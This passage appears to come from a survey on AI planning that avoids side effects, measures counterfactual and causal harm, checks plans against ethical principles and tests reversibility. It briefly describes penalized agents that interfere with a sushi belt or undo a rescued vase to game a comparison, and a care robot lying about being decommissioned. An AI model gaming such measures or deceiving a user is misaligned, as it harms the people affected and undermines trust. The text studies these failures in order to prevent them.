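The check takes time proportional to the number of effects times the length of the conditions. For restore conditions, the planner first finds a plan for the goal and then adds clean-up steps, giving up on any it can't achieve. This can fail if the first phase chooses an action that makes a permanent mess when a cleaner one was available. Weld and Etzioni did not meet this problem in the cases they studied, and they point out that most actions in kitchens and software are reversible. The problem is more likely for a robot that can't undo some of its actions, for example one that can't put soup back in a bowl.

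Later work has made such conditions faster to handle. In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) study planning where a given formula must stay false throughout the plan. Their planner learns during its search which states inevitably lead to the forbidden condition, and it often did better than discarding only the states where the condition holds. Someone still has to name the conditions for all of these methods.

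### Counting changed facts and lost abilities

Klassen and colleagues' simplest measure needs no such list and counts a plan's side effects. If *I* is the set of facts true at the start, *E* the set true at the end and *G* the set in the goal, the side effects are the facts in *E* but in neither *I* nor *G*, and the negations of the facts in *I* but not in *E*. The planner looks for a plan with the fewest side effects. Unlike a strict requirement, this always gives a plan if the goal is achievable.

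The count treats a spilled bowl and a moved chair alike, so Klassen and colleagues also define side effects by what other agents can no longer do. A plan has a goal side effect on an agent if the agent could have achieved some goal before the plan but can't afterwards. Given a list *H* of pairs of goals and agents, with a weight *w* for each pair, the score of a plan is

Σ *w*(*g*, *i*) · [agent *i* can no longer achieve *g*], over all pairs (*g*, *i*) in *H*,

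where the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. If each weight is the probability that agent *i* acts next and wants *g*, the plan with the lowest score is the least likely to get in the next agent's way. Klassen and McIlraith, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, suggest that experience could supply these probabilities, since library visitors, for instance, often want to borrow a book.

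A policy side effect is a weaker kind of interference, in which another agent can no longer achieve its goal by the policy it had planned to use. Suppose the hospital robot rides up in a goods lift that nobody can call from another floor, and a porter downstairs had planned to take a trolley up in it. If he can walk upstairs and send the lift back down, he can still achieve his goal, but not by his original policy. Every goal side effect is also a policy side effect for any policy that would have achieved the goal.

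These definitions all miss changes that somebody reverses before the plan ends. Klassen and McIlraith therefore also consider adding up the changes after every step, which would count a front door left open during a trip to buy groceries.

### Turning the count into a planning problem

Klassen and colleagues compute these plans by rewriting the problem to penalize side effects. To count changed facts, they add an action called "end", which the robot can take once it reaches the goal and which stops all ordinary actions. For each fact outside the goal, the planner must then add one of two bookkeeping actions: "unchanged", which has no penalty but requires the fact to have its original value, or "changed", which has a penalty of 1 and requires it to have a different value. The plan with the lowest total penalty therefore changes the fewest facts. Ordinary actions have no penalty, so the planner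 may choose a very long detour to avoid changing one fact.

For policy side effects, the program works backwards through each of the other agents' plans to find what must be true for the rest of that plan to succeed. The planner incurs a penalty equal to the pair's weight if none of these conditions holds at the end.

Goal side effects take more work because the other agents may find new plans. After the robot reaches its goal, a "clone" action stores a copy of the state. Each of the other agents then tries to reach its goal, and a "reset" action restores the copy before the next attempt. Each goal that the planner marks as failed adds a penalty equal to its weight. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues prove in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* (2022) that the optimal plans for all three rewritten problems are exactly those with the lowest side-effect scores.

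### Results with trucks, planes and painting robots

In one of the test problems, a robot truck has to reach a factory and leaves oil on every cell it touches, and animals can't enter oily cells. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. Driving straight to the factory blocks all three goals. The truck can clean up to three cells, which is enough to keep two of the goals achievable.

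The other problems are adaptations of competition problems about planes, painting robots and warehouse hoists. The totals over ten problems, with all weights equal to 1, are:

| What the planner minimises | Changed facts | Blocked policies (of 52) | Blocked goals (of 27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary planning) | 77 | 40 | 6 |
| Changed facts | 50 | 33 | 4 |
| Blocked policies | not reported | 11 | not reported |
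| Blocked goals | not reported | not reported | 1 |

Changing fewer facts did little to help the other agents. In the truck problem, the number of changed facts fell from 17 to 13, but all three animal goals stayed blocked. In one painting problem, the number fell from six to two, but the new plan blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left achievable. Minimising blocked policies or goals worked much better, though the researchers gave the planner the same list of policies or goals that they used to score it.

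Ordinary planning took about half a second per problem, while planning to limit side effects took between 5 and 97 seconds, plus up to 18 seconds to rewrite the problem. Irrelevant objects made it slower still. When the researchers tripled the number of objects other than hoists in one warehouse problem, the time for rewriting and for minimising changed facts rose from 8 seconds to 213, while the ordinary planning time didn't change. This is a serious difficulty for large learned models, where people are most likely to overlook a side effect.

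### Two routes with uncertain outcomes

Klassen and colleagues assume that each action has one outcome. With several outcomes, a policy can end in different states, each with its own side effects. Consider every execution in which the robot follows a strong cyclic policy π until it reaches the goal. Let End(π) be the set of states in which these executions stop, and let SE(*s*) be the set of side effects in end state *s*, by the same definition as before. Three measures then apply to the policy:

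- Possible side effects occur in at least one end state: ⋃ SE(*s*).
- Certain side effects occur in every end state: ⋂ SE(*s*).
- The worst case is the largest number that occur together: max |SE(*s*)|.

Suppose the robot can take the tray along the corridor or up in the goods lift. On either route, an attempt may change nothing, in which case the robot tries again. A successful delivery along the corridor may also spill the soup and wet the floor. A delivery by lift never spills the soup, but it always leaves the lift at the ward's floor.

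| Measure | Corridor | Lift |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | soup spilled, floor wet | lift upstairs |
| Certain | none | lift upstairs |
| Worst case | 2 changed facts | 1 changed fact |
| Average, if one delivery in a thousand spills | 0.002 changed facts | 1 changed fact |

Minimising the worst case selects the lift, while minimising the side effects that are certain to happen selects the corridor. The worst case is the better guide if a spill could burn someone, because a list of certain side effects would leave the spill out. If the soup is cold, the lift's certain side effects outweigh the benefit of avoiding one wet floor in a thousand trips. The first three measures can't distinguish the corridor from the ramp that spills every second bowl.

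The list of possible side effects is most useful for showing to a person, but its length can overstate the worst case because some of the effects may never occur together. For example, if spilled soup lands either on the floor or on the robot, the list includes both changes, though no single delivery causes both.

A side effect that is certain under one policy may be avoidable by choosing another. Klassen and McIlraith call a side effect necessary if every plan that achieves the goal causes it, and discretionary otherwise. Moving the lift is a discretionary side effect here because the corridor is available. Klassen and McIlraith suggest that an unsafe necessary side effect may be a reason not to pursue the goal at all.

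Retrying matters if the measure adds up changes after every step. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) defines a policy's worst case as the highest total cost of any execution that reaches the end, and treats this cost as unbounded if the policy can loop, even when fairness guarantees that the agent eventually leaves the loop. A running total of side effects can likewise be unbounded when the robot keeps retrying after a spill. Counting only the changes in the end state keeps the worst case bounded, because there are finitely many end states.

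Weld and Etzioni's conditions also become stricter when actions have several possible outcomes. If a dont-disturb condition has to hold on every execution, any possibility of a spill, however remote, rules out the corridor. For lost abilities, the modeller has to decide when another agent counts as able to achieve a goal. Suppose a porter's trolley may get across a wet floor or tip over for good. The porter still has a weak policy but no longer a strong cyclic one, so a test that requires only a weak policy would not detect the lost ability.

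### Counts that depend on the choice of facts

The lift has the better worst case only because the model records a spill as two facts, "the soup is spilled" and "the floor is wet". Without the second fact, the two routes tie. If the modeller also recorded "the bowl is empty", a spill would count three times. A modeller can therefore reverse a planner's choice by changing only how many facts describe the same event.

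Some of this dependence is harmless. If the model has a separate fact "the tray is in the kitchen", delivering the tray makes that fact false, which counts as a side effect. Every successful policy has this side effect, so it doesn't affect the comparison. When the dependence does affect the comparison, Klassen and colleagues suggest giving facts different weights, which at least makes the modeller's judgement visible.

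Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, count lost possibilities instead of changed facts. Let *R*(*x*; *y*) be the highest probability with which any policy gets from state *x* to state *y*. The penalty for being in state *x* when the comparison state is *b* is

*d*(*x*; *b*) = (1/|*S*|) · Σ max(*R*(*b*; *y*) − *R*(*x*; *y*), 0), over all states *y* in the set *S*.

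Suppose that nobody can undo a spill or bring the lift back, and that the floor gets wet exactly when soup spills. Ignoring the tray, the model has three facts and therefore eight states, and the robot can reach four of them at the start. Spilling the soup and moving the lift each make two of those four unreachable, so each has a penalty of 2/8. Recording the spill as two facts no longer doubles its penalty.

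The results still depend on which facts the model records. If it also records which of five soups is in the bowl, and the robot can swap them, 12 states are reachable at the start. A spill now makes ten of them unreachable, and moving the lift makes six unreachable. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) repeat earlier advice to avoid descriptions that are too detailed. They add that an advanced system might change its own description of the world, and then nobody would control how detailed it is.

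Scores based on other agents' goals depend less on how many facts describe a spill, but they need a list of goals. One solution is to make up the goals. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) penalised changes in an agent's ability to pursue a single randomly generated goal, which was enough to avoid many side effects. However, their method protects the agent's own abilities. Klassen and colleagues object that a tall robot can put something on a high shelf, out of reach of shorter agents, without limiting itself. *Be Considerate* (2021) extends Klassen and colleagues' approach to probabilistic models and considers the wellbeing of others as well as their abilities.

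### Side effects that someone wants

A strict rule against irreversible changes would forbid making an omelette, because that requires breaking eggs. Krakovna and colleagues subtract the penalty from the reward for the task, so a large enough reward can justify breaking the eggs, but not breaking a vase that the agent could easily have walked around. Weld and Etzioni ask how many eggs the agent should break, and suggest also instructing it to use as little of a valuable resource as possible. They note that finding the plan that uses the least may require examining every plan.

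Reducing total change can also make things worse. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of its waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. If the controller found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, the penalty would discourage that too. Measures that count only losses avoid part of this problem, because they do not penalize giving another agent a new ability.

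A robot can also ask the user which side effects are acceptable. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, the agent may change only the features of its environment that the user has explicitly permitted it to change. It chooses its questions to limit how far its policy could fall short of the best safe one. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a later paper by the same researchers, describes an agent that tries to ask about as few side effects as possible before it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. The nurse with the 400-fact model could then answer one question about the lift instead of listing 400 permissions.

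### Doing nothing has effects too

All the counts so far compare the end of a plan with its start, which works if only the robot changes anything. If a visitor shuts the ward door during a delivery, the robot's score includes the shut door. The robot can then lower its score by opening the door again, or by keeping visitors away from it. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrate this problem with a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt. If nobody interferes, a hungry person eats the sushi at the end of the belt. An agent penalised for irreversible changes from the starting state takes the dish off the belt to prevent this, although its task does not involve the sushi.

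The usual reply is to compare the result with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent no longer has a reason to interfere. But this comparison can lead an agent to undo its own work. In another example, an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so after collecting the reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt to match that outcome.

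Comparing each action with doing nothing for one step removes this incentive, but it also removes the incentive for useful tidying. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, after which the wind may knock over a vase. The agent receives the whole penalty when it opens the door, whether or not it shuts the door behind it. They consider the problem unsolved. They also point out that doing nothing isn't always safe, such as when the agent is driving on a motorway.

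Nondeterminism complicates this further, because doing nothing also has several possible outcomes. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) rewards agents for staying able to do later tasks. Its method also protects against interference, but the paper leaves extending that protection to random environments for future work. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of states with and without the agent's actions, instead of comparing two particular courses of events.

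In a model without probabilities, a modeller can count as side effects only the changes that are possible when the robot acts but impossible when it does nothing. If a visitor may shut the door at any time, a shut door doesn't count against the robot. But this method then also misses the side effect when the robot knocks the door shut with its tray.

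## Deciding whether an outcome is a harm the agent caused

If a robot knocks a hospital ward door shut, the door may block a draught or prevent a doctor from entering. Before a program can determine whether the shut door is a harm, the modeller has to assign values to the outcomes, decide whose values to use, and choose a default action to compare with what the agent did.

### Values, people and a default

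For a patient waiting for lunch, the modeller might assign 1 to soup that arrives in its bowl, 0 to no soup, and −5 to burns from hot soup. The model must also include facts that determine which of these outcomes happened, such as "the patient has burns".

The modeller has to specify whose values the model uses. Soup spilled on the corridor floor deprives the patient of lunch and gives a cleaner extra work. If the modeller adds everyone's values together, a gain for one person can hide a loss for another, so keeping a separate set for each person is safer. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) uses the preferences of the person affected, whether or not the agent knows about them. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) usually does the same but allows other choices, such as using the parent's values to decide whether a parent harms a child by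 refusing an ice cream.

Whether an outcome is a harm depends just as much on the default action. Suppose the soup spills on the corridor floor and the patient gets nothing, an outcome with value 0. If the default is to leave the tray in the kitchen, the patient would have had nothing anyway, so there is no harm. If the default is to call a porter who always delivers, the patient has lost a lunch and the harm is 1.

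### Harm as a comparison with what would have happened

Richens and colleagues start from a widely accepted definition in philosophy, the counterfactual comparative account. An action harms a person if that person would have been better off had the agent not taken it. They replace "not taken it" with "taken the default action" and turn the definition into a formula. If the agent takes action *a* in a given state and the outcome is *y*, the harm compared with the default ā is

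*h*(*a*, *y*) = Σ P(*Y*_ā = *y*\* | *a*, *y*) · max(0, *U*(ā, *y*\*) − *U*(*a*, *y*)), over all outcomes *y*\*.

*U* is the value to the person. P(*Y*_ā = *y*\* | *a*, *y*) is the probability that the default would have led to *y*\*, given what actually happened after *a*. The maximum removes cases in which the person would have been worse off under the default. Those cases count towards the benefit, whose formula reverses the subtraction. To judge an action beforehand, one averages the harm and the benefit over its possible outcomes. The expected benefit minus the expected harm always equals the difference in expected value between the action and the default.

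Their main example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% recover. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. If recovery has the value 1, death has the value 0 and the default is no treatment, the results are:

| | Recovery rate | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
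|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died without it. Treatment 2 kills some patients who would have recovered on their own. If the allergy is independent of the ability to recover, these make up 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of all patients.

A planner that maximises expected value is indifferent between the treatments. To make it prefer treatment 1, Richens and colleagues subtract a multiple of the harm *h* from the value *U*, giving *V* = *U* − λ*h*, where λ sets how strongly the agent avoids harm.

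Avoiding harm in this way differs from avoiding risk. In another of their examples, Alice has an investment with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, add a guaranteed $10 to the return, or cancel the investment and give back her $80. An assistant that penalises variance never chooses the guaranteed $10. It resizes the investment or, if it is cautious enough, cancels it, because the penalty covers losses that the market would have caused anyway. An assistant that penalises harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, takes the guaranteed $10 once λ is large enough.

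Attaching a fixed penalty to deaths after treatment 2 would be simpler, but it would not guarantee the same behaviour in general. Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, for any fixed scoring of actions and outcomes, some change in how the outcomes come about will make the highest-scoring action needlessly harmful, even if the agent learns the new probabilities.

### Outcomes that would have been bad anyway

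Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice hadn't. Bob would have lost the clubs either way, so the formula gives a harm of zero, although Alice clearly harmed him. Richens and colleagues handle this case by holding Eve's actual behaviour fixed. Eve did not rob Bob, so without Alice's theft he would still have his clubs, and the harm is 1.

Holding other people's behaviour fixed isn't always right. Suppose a thief takes $1 from Bob, which prevents another thief from taking $2. Or suppose Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't reach him, shoots him to spare him the pain. The two stories have the same causal structure, but intuitively the first thief harmed Bob and Alice did not. Richens and colleagues therefore hold the second thief's behaviour fixed but not Eve's, and leave the choice of whether to hold behaviour fixed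 to whoever is asking if there was harm.

Beckers and colleagues object that this choice gives a modeller too much freedom to tailor the result. They start from a general definition of causation and replace the default action with a default utility *d*, a level of wellbeing against which to judge the outcome. In their account, an action *a* harms a person if

- the value of the outcome is below *d*, and
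- there is an alternative *a*′ such that *a* rather than *a*′ caused this outcome rather than a better one.

To test the second condition, we replace *a* with *a*′ and may hold other facts at their actual values. This handles the case of the stolen golf clubs without a special rule. The action "strictly" harms the person if, in addition, *a*′ would not in fact have led to something worse.

Both conditions are necessary. If Batman keeps his golf clubs instead of giving them to Robin, Robin is worse off than if he had received them. But Robin had no reason to expect them, so his value is not below the default and there is no harm. If an operation can relieve a disease only temporarily, the patient remains below a default of good health. But no alternative would have been better, so a successful operation does no harm.

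Beckers and colleagues apply the definition to a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead. A crash is eight seconds away, and the manufacturer assumes that Bob, the driver, needs ten seconds to take control. The car steers into a safety fence and injures him. Suppose the utility is 1 for no injury, 0.5 for hitting the fence and 0 for the crash, and the default utility is 1. If we hold fixed that the cars did not collide, Bob would have been unhurt without the steering, so the car harmed him. The harm is not strict, because the car would actually have crashed if it had done nothing.

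Bob claims that he could have swerved safely if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the model includes alerting him as an action, the harm is strict. The counterfactual formula gives a harm of 0 if the default is to do nothing and 0.5 if the default is to alert him. Either account can therefore miss a harm if the model leaves out an action.

The accounts disagree more sharply in four other cases:

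| Case | Counterfactual harm | Causal account |
|---|---|---|
| An officer doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier, whom an enemy would have shot either way | none | harm |
| A patient dies after treatment 1 but would have survived treatment 2 | none, compared with no treatment | harm |
| Alice steals money from Bob, and Eve gives him the same amount | the amount stolen, if Eve's gift stays fixed | none, if *d* is what Bob had at first |
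| A patient has a severe allergic reaction to the standard treatment | none, if the standard treatment is the default | harm |

Richens and colleagues raise the first three cases against the causal account. In the officer's case, one sharpshooter will fire if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will fire if he doesn't. The causal account lets us hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire. A rescue would then have saved the soldier, so the officer counts as having harmed him. This is hard to accept, since nothing the officer could have done would have saved the soldier.

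The case of the patient who dies after treatment 1 is a less clear objection. Richens and colleagues grant that comparing with the best available action may suit a doctor who can tell which treatment will work. For a doctor who can't, this comparison counts ordinary bad luck as harm. Beckers and colleagues cite the allergic reaction as an objection to the counterfactual account, and the reply depends on how one chooses the default.

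Deciding whether an action caused an outcome is also intractable in general, because a program may have to try many alternatives to the action and many sets of facts to hold fixed. Beckers and colleagues expect this to matter little, since the models used to judge harm will probably be small. Richens and colleagues reply that even a simple choice of drug dose has infinitely many alternatives.

### Checking a plan against ethical principles

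A program can check whether a plan satisfies an ethical principle instead of measuring harm. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel proposed this in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2019). In *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020), Krarup, Krivic and colleagues describe writing each principle as a logical formula and testing whether the plan makes it true. In their example, a care robot wants an elderly man, Frank, to exercise. It can beg him, or it can lie that its owners will decommission it if he stays unhealthy. If the modeller marks lying as bad in itself, the plan that uses the lie fails a principle against intrinsically bad actions, and the plan that uses begging passes.

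A later paper, *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022), gives precise versions of three principles. The modeller assigns a value to every fact and action, and a negative value means "bad".

- Deontology: no action in the plan is bad.
- Utilitarianism: no reachable state has a higher total value than the plan's final state.
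- Do no harm: the plan did not cause any bad fact that holds in the final state. A plan causes a fact if the fact is an effect of one of its actions.

The trolley problem, where pulling a lever saves five people but kills one, illustrates the difference. The fact that the five will die has the value −5, and its negation has the value 5. For the one person, the values are −1 and 1.

| Plan | Total value at the end | Utilitarianism | Do no harm |
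|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever | 5 − 1 = 4 | passes | fails |
| Refrain | −5 + 1 = −4 | fails | passes |

Refraining passes the do-no-harm test because the five people's deaths are not an effect of any action in the plan. Both plans pass the deontological test because neither action is bad in itself.

This test of causation needs no default action, but it is crude. An action that opens a gas valve counts as causing the valve to be open even if it was already open. The test also covers only the effects listed in an action's description. If the modeller derived the one death from a law about the train's movement, pulling the lever would pass unless the test also included effects derived from that law.

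Krarup and colleagues can use an ordinary planner to find plans that satisfy the do-no-harm principle. For each bad fact, they add a marker that becomes true when an action produces that fact. The goal then requires that either the bad fact or its marker is false at the end.

These methods assume that each action has one outcome, as Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, point out. The marker should still work with several outcomes if the modeller puts it inside the right one:

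```
(oneof (and)
       (and (patient-burnt) (burn-produced)))
```

If nothing can undo a burn, a strong cyclic policy for the extended goal can't include any action that might burn the patient. This restriction may be too strict when the soup is only lukewarm. The utilitarian test is harder to adapt, because the robot may need luck to reach the best reachable state.

### Two corridors with the same outcomes

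To apply the counterfactual formula, one must know how the default would have turned out on the same occasion that the action went badly. A list of outcomes doesn't contain this information.

Suppose the robot takes the left corridor, and the default is the right one. Soup that arrives has the value 1, and spilled soup has the value 0. Each corridor leads to a spill half the time, so in a nondeterministic model both actions have the same two outcomes. There is a harm exactly when the soup spills on the left but would have arrived safely on the right. How often this happens depends on what causes the spills:

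| Cause of the spills | Would spill on both | Left only | Right only | Neither | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the bowls have a crack and leak on either route | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Each floor is wet half the time, independently, and a wet floor always causes a spill | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A cleaner wets exactly one floor each day, at random, and a wet floor always causes a spill | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

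The expected harm can therefore be 0, 0.25 or 0.5 for the same two lists of outcomes. Adding probabilities to the lists would not distinguish the three cases, since each corridor has a spill probability of one half in all of them.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies what an observer can infer about an AI system's beliefs from its behaviour. It proves that data on how often each action succeeds can only narrow the expected harm to a range. For the two corridors, the range is 0 to 0.5, so even a million trips down each corridor would leave all three rows possible.

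When the outcome has only two values, the harm can't exceed the chance that the action goes badly or the chance that the default goes well. It also can't be less than the amount by which the action lowers the chance of a good outcome. For both medical treatments, these limits give a range from 0 to 0.2, so recovery rates alone can't show that treatment 1 is harmless and treatment 2 is not.

A common shortcut is to assume that the two results are independent, which Richens and colleagues say is standard in clinical trials. For treatment 1, this assumption gives a harm of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, but the true harm is zero.

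### Hidden facts that decide the outcome

To determine the harm, the modeller has to describe what decides each outcome and whether the same thing would have decided the default's outcome. Richens and colleagues use a structural causal model, in which each variable is a fixed function of its causes and of hidden factors, and all the randomness comes from the hidden factors. Once the values of these factors are known, the result of every action can be worked out, including those the agent didn't take.

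In a planning language, the modeller can replace `oneof` with conditions on hidden facts:

```
; left corridor
(when (or (bowl-cracked) (left-wet))
      (soup-spilled))
; right corridor
(when (or (bowl-cracked) (right-wet))
      (soup-spilled))
```

The three explanations for the spills then differ only in which combinations of hidden facts can occur. With the cleaner, for instance, exactly one of "left-wet" and "right-wet" is true. The robot can't see these facts before it sets off, so its planner can keep using the version with `oneof`. The version with hidden facts is for judging harm.

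The extended situation calculus nearly provides this information, since an action and the environment's reaction together determine the result. But if the reaction to taking the left corridor was "bump", the modeller still has to specify what the reaction to taking the right corridor would have been.

An experiment can't directly show whether soup that spilled in one corridor would also have spilled in another, because nobody can send the same bowl down both at the same moment. A simulator can make this comparison by repeating the trip with the same random numbers and a different action. The result is only as accurate as the simulator's model of what causes spills.

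### May harm, must harm, did harm

Including hidden facts in the model lets us distinguish three claims that people often confuse. An action *may* harm someone if, under at least one possible combination of hidden facts, that person would have been better off under the default. It *must* harm them if this is true under every possible combination. It *did* harm them if this is true under the combination that actually held.

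None of these questions needs probabilities. Sometimes they don't even need the hidden facts, because the values in the two lists of outcomes are enough:

| Question | Certainly yes | Certainly no |
|---|---|---|
| May it harm? | Its worst outcome is worse than the default's worst, or its best is worse than the default's best | Its worst outcome is at least as good as the default's best |
| Must it harm? | Its best outcome is worse than the default's worst | Its worst outcome is at least as good as the default's worst, or its best is at least as good as the default's best |
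| Did it harm? | The actual outcome is worse than the default's worst | The actual outcome is at least as good as the default's best |

In all other cases, the answer depends on the hidden facts. The first "yes" holds because even the default's worst outcome is better than the action's worst outcome, so when the action has its worst outcome, the default would have led to a better one.

Suppose "carry" has the values 1, 0 and −5, and the default is to leave the tray in the kitchen, which always gives 0. "Carry" may harm the patient, since −5 is worse than 0, but it need not, since 1 is better. It did harm the patient if they end up with burns, but not if the soup lands on the floor. The lists of values are enough to decide all of these cases because the default has only one outcome.

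In the corridor example, the lists show that taking the left corridor need not harm the patient. They don't show whether it could, or whether it did after a spill. Depending on the hidden facts, taking the left corridor can cause harm if wet floors cause all the spills, but not if cracked bowls do. Someone investigating a spill can look for evidence of these facts, such as a crack in the bowl, which shows that the soup would have leaked on either route.

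A model without probabilities can't show how much harm to expect, or how likely a particular spill is to have been a harm. With the probabilities in the corridor example, if there is a spill, the chance that taking the left corridor did harm is 0 with the cracked bowls, 0.5 with independent wet floors and 1 with the cleaner.

### Judging the decision instead of the harm

Because an agent can make a reasonable decision and still harm someone, Kolker and colleagues judge the decision. For each possible outcome of a policy, they check whether the agent would have grounds for regret. Under a given moral theory, it would if another policy had better prospects beforehand and has a better possible outcome than this one. To calculate a policy's "non-acceptability", they multiply each outcome's probability by the number of grounds for regret it gives, then add the results. The planner looks for the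 policy with the lowest total.

In their example, Hal has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. If he waits, he has a 60% chance of dying in each of the two hours before his next delivery, so he survives with probability 0.4² = 0.16. If he steals at once, the probabilities are 0.6 that both survive, 0.15 that only Hal dies, 0.15 that only Carla dies and 0.1 that both die. If each death has a value of −10, waiting has an expected value of −8.4 and stealing has an expected value of −5.

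Suppose these are the only two policies and the only theory is to maximise expected value. Waiting then has a non-acceptability of 0.84, because Hal dies in 84% of cases and stealing, which has better prospects, might have saved both people. Stealing has a non-acceptability of zero, even though it may kill Carla. If the people responsible for the system rank a rule against theft above expected value, the criticism of waiting no longer applies, because the rule favours waiting, and every outcome of stealing is open to criticism instead.

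This method needs probabilities. It doesn't need hidden facts, because it compares outcomes of different policies whether or not they could occur on the same occasion, so it can't distinguish the three explanations for the spills in the corridors. Both routes have the same expected value, so neither gives grounds for regret. Kolker and colleagues also mention a method by Grandi and colleagues that doesn't use probabilities. It treats uncertainty about other agents' actions optimistically, pessimistically or so as to avoid blame.

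### Choosing the default

The most obvious objection to comparing with a default is that a modeller can get almost any verdict by choosing a suitable one. Richens and colleagues reply that a question about harm is incomplete without a comparison, just as a question about a drug's effectiveness is. Often the question implies which comparison to use. For a patient who died after treatment 1, the natural comparison is no treatment. For a doctor who gave no treatment when the guidelines required treatment 1, it is treatment 1. For a passer-by with no duty to help, it is also no treatment.

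Beckers and colleagues take a similar view of their default utility. A customer who leaves no tip arguably harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. The two cases can have the same actions and values and differ only in the default.

Making the recommended action the default can hide harm, as the case of the allergic patient shows. If the doctor follows the guidelines and the guidelines are the default, no outcome can count as a harm under the formula, however badly the patient reacts. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a basis for comparison, and that no action is harmful compared with itself. To find out whether the treatment harmed the patient, one should compare it with no treatment.

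That reply works for a person who can choose a new comparison for each question, but not for a program with one fixed default. If the hospital makes the robot's usual route the default, the program will never report a harm on that route, even after a scalding. If the default is to leave the tray in the kitchen, the program will detect the scalding but never count a missed lunch as a harm, although delivering lunch is the robot's job. It therefore makes sense to compute the harm for both defaults and state which default each result uses.

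People with different interests will also prefer different defaults. Beckers and colleagues describe a patient who dies because an automated system missed an operable brain tumour. The family compares the outcome with what a human doctor would probably have achieved. The hospital argues that using the system is the best policy overall, so the only fair comparison is with other outcomes under that policy. A formal model can't settle this dispute, but it can show that the two sides disagree about the default rather than about what happened.

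One way to avoid the choice is to compare the action with every alternative and take the largest harm. As with treatment 1, this can count bad luck as harm. For the hospital robot, the rule would count every spill as a harm whenever another route would have been dry that day.

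## Checking whether an outcome can be undone

A modeller can use the action model alone to check whether the agent could get back to the state it was in before it acted. Judging harm, by contrast, requires values and a default, and people can dispute both. If the hospital robot can fetch the tray from the ward and refill the bowl in the kitchen, it can undo a messy delivery. If it has no way to refill the bowl, the spill is permanent.

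An action is reversible only if the agent can return to the earlier state from every possible outcome. If the agent can't undo a soup spill, delivering soup is irreversible, even if the agent can fetch the tray after a clean delivery. Weld and Etzioni's "restore" conditions are different because they require an agent to put only particular facts back after reaching its goal. Reversibility concerns the whole state, and a program can check it before the agent acts.

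### Undoing an action that has one outcome

Daum, Torralba and colleagues studied this question for classical models in *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* (2016). They call an action undoable in a state if some sequence of actions leads from its result back to exactly that state. Undoing a single action can take several steps. In a test problem about air travel, for example, undoing a flight requires refueling, flying back and refueling again.

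Cloud computing was one motive for checking whether an outcome can be undone. Many routine commands, such as adding a second machine to a database server, restart the server, and the restart may overwrite settings that no available command can restore. An administrator would want to know this before running the command. An earlier program checked every state in which a command was possible, which is impractical for large models.

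Daum and colleagues instead use a planner to find a plan that works without full knowledge of the earlier state. Extra facts record the original value of everything the action didn't touch, and the goal is to restore all those values. The plan can observe facts and branch on them, which matters for a satellite that has switched off an instrument. Switching the instrument on again loses its calibration, so the satellite has to turn to a calibration target, recalibrate and turn back, and the right turns depend on where it was pointing.

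An agent does not always need to return to exactly the same state. Daum and colleagues call an action rectifiable if the agent can afterwards reach a state in which every fact that was true before is true again, perhaps along with others. In a test problem about watching a film, for example, rewinding the film is not undoable, because nothing can make it "not rewound" again. It is rectifiable, because the only fact it makes false is that the counter stands at zero, and the viewer can reset the counter.

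This weaker test assumes that an extra true fact never makes things worse, so its result depends on how the facts are worded. If the robot's model records a spill only as "the soup is spilled", a kitchen with soup on the floor passes the test, because it counts as at least as good as a kitchen without it. If the model includes the fact "the soup is in the bowl", the same spill fails the test until somebody refills the bowl.

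### Weak and strong reversibility

With several outcomes, the agent may need luck on the way back too. In 2024, Med, Chrpa and colleagues, in *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions*, therefore defined two grades. Take an action *a* in a state *s*:

- *a* is weakly reversible if, after each of its outcomes, a policy has at least one execution that ends in *s*.
- *a* is strongly reversible if, after each of its outcomes, *s* is the only state in which the policy can stop, and the policy can still reach *s* from every state along the way.

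"Strong" here corresponds to a strong cyclic solution, so the guarantee relies on fairness.

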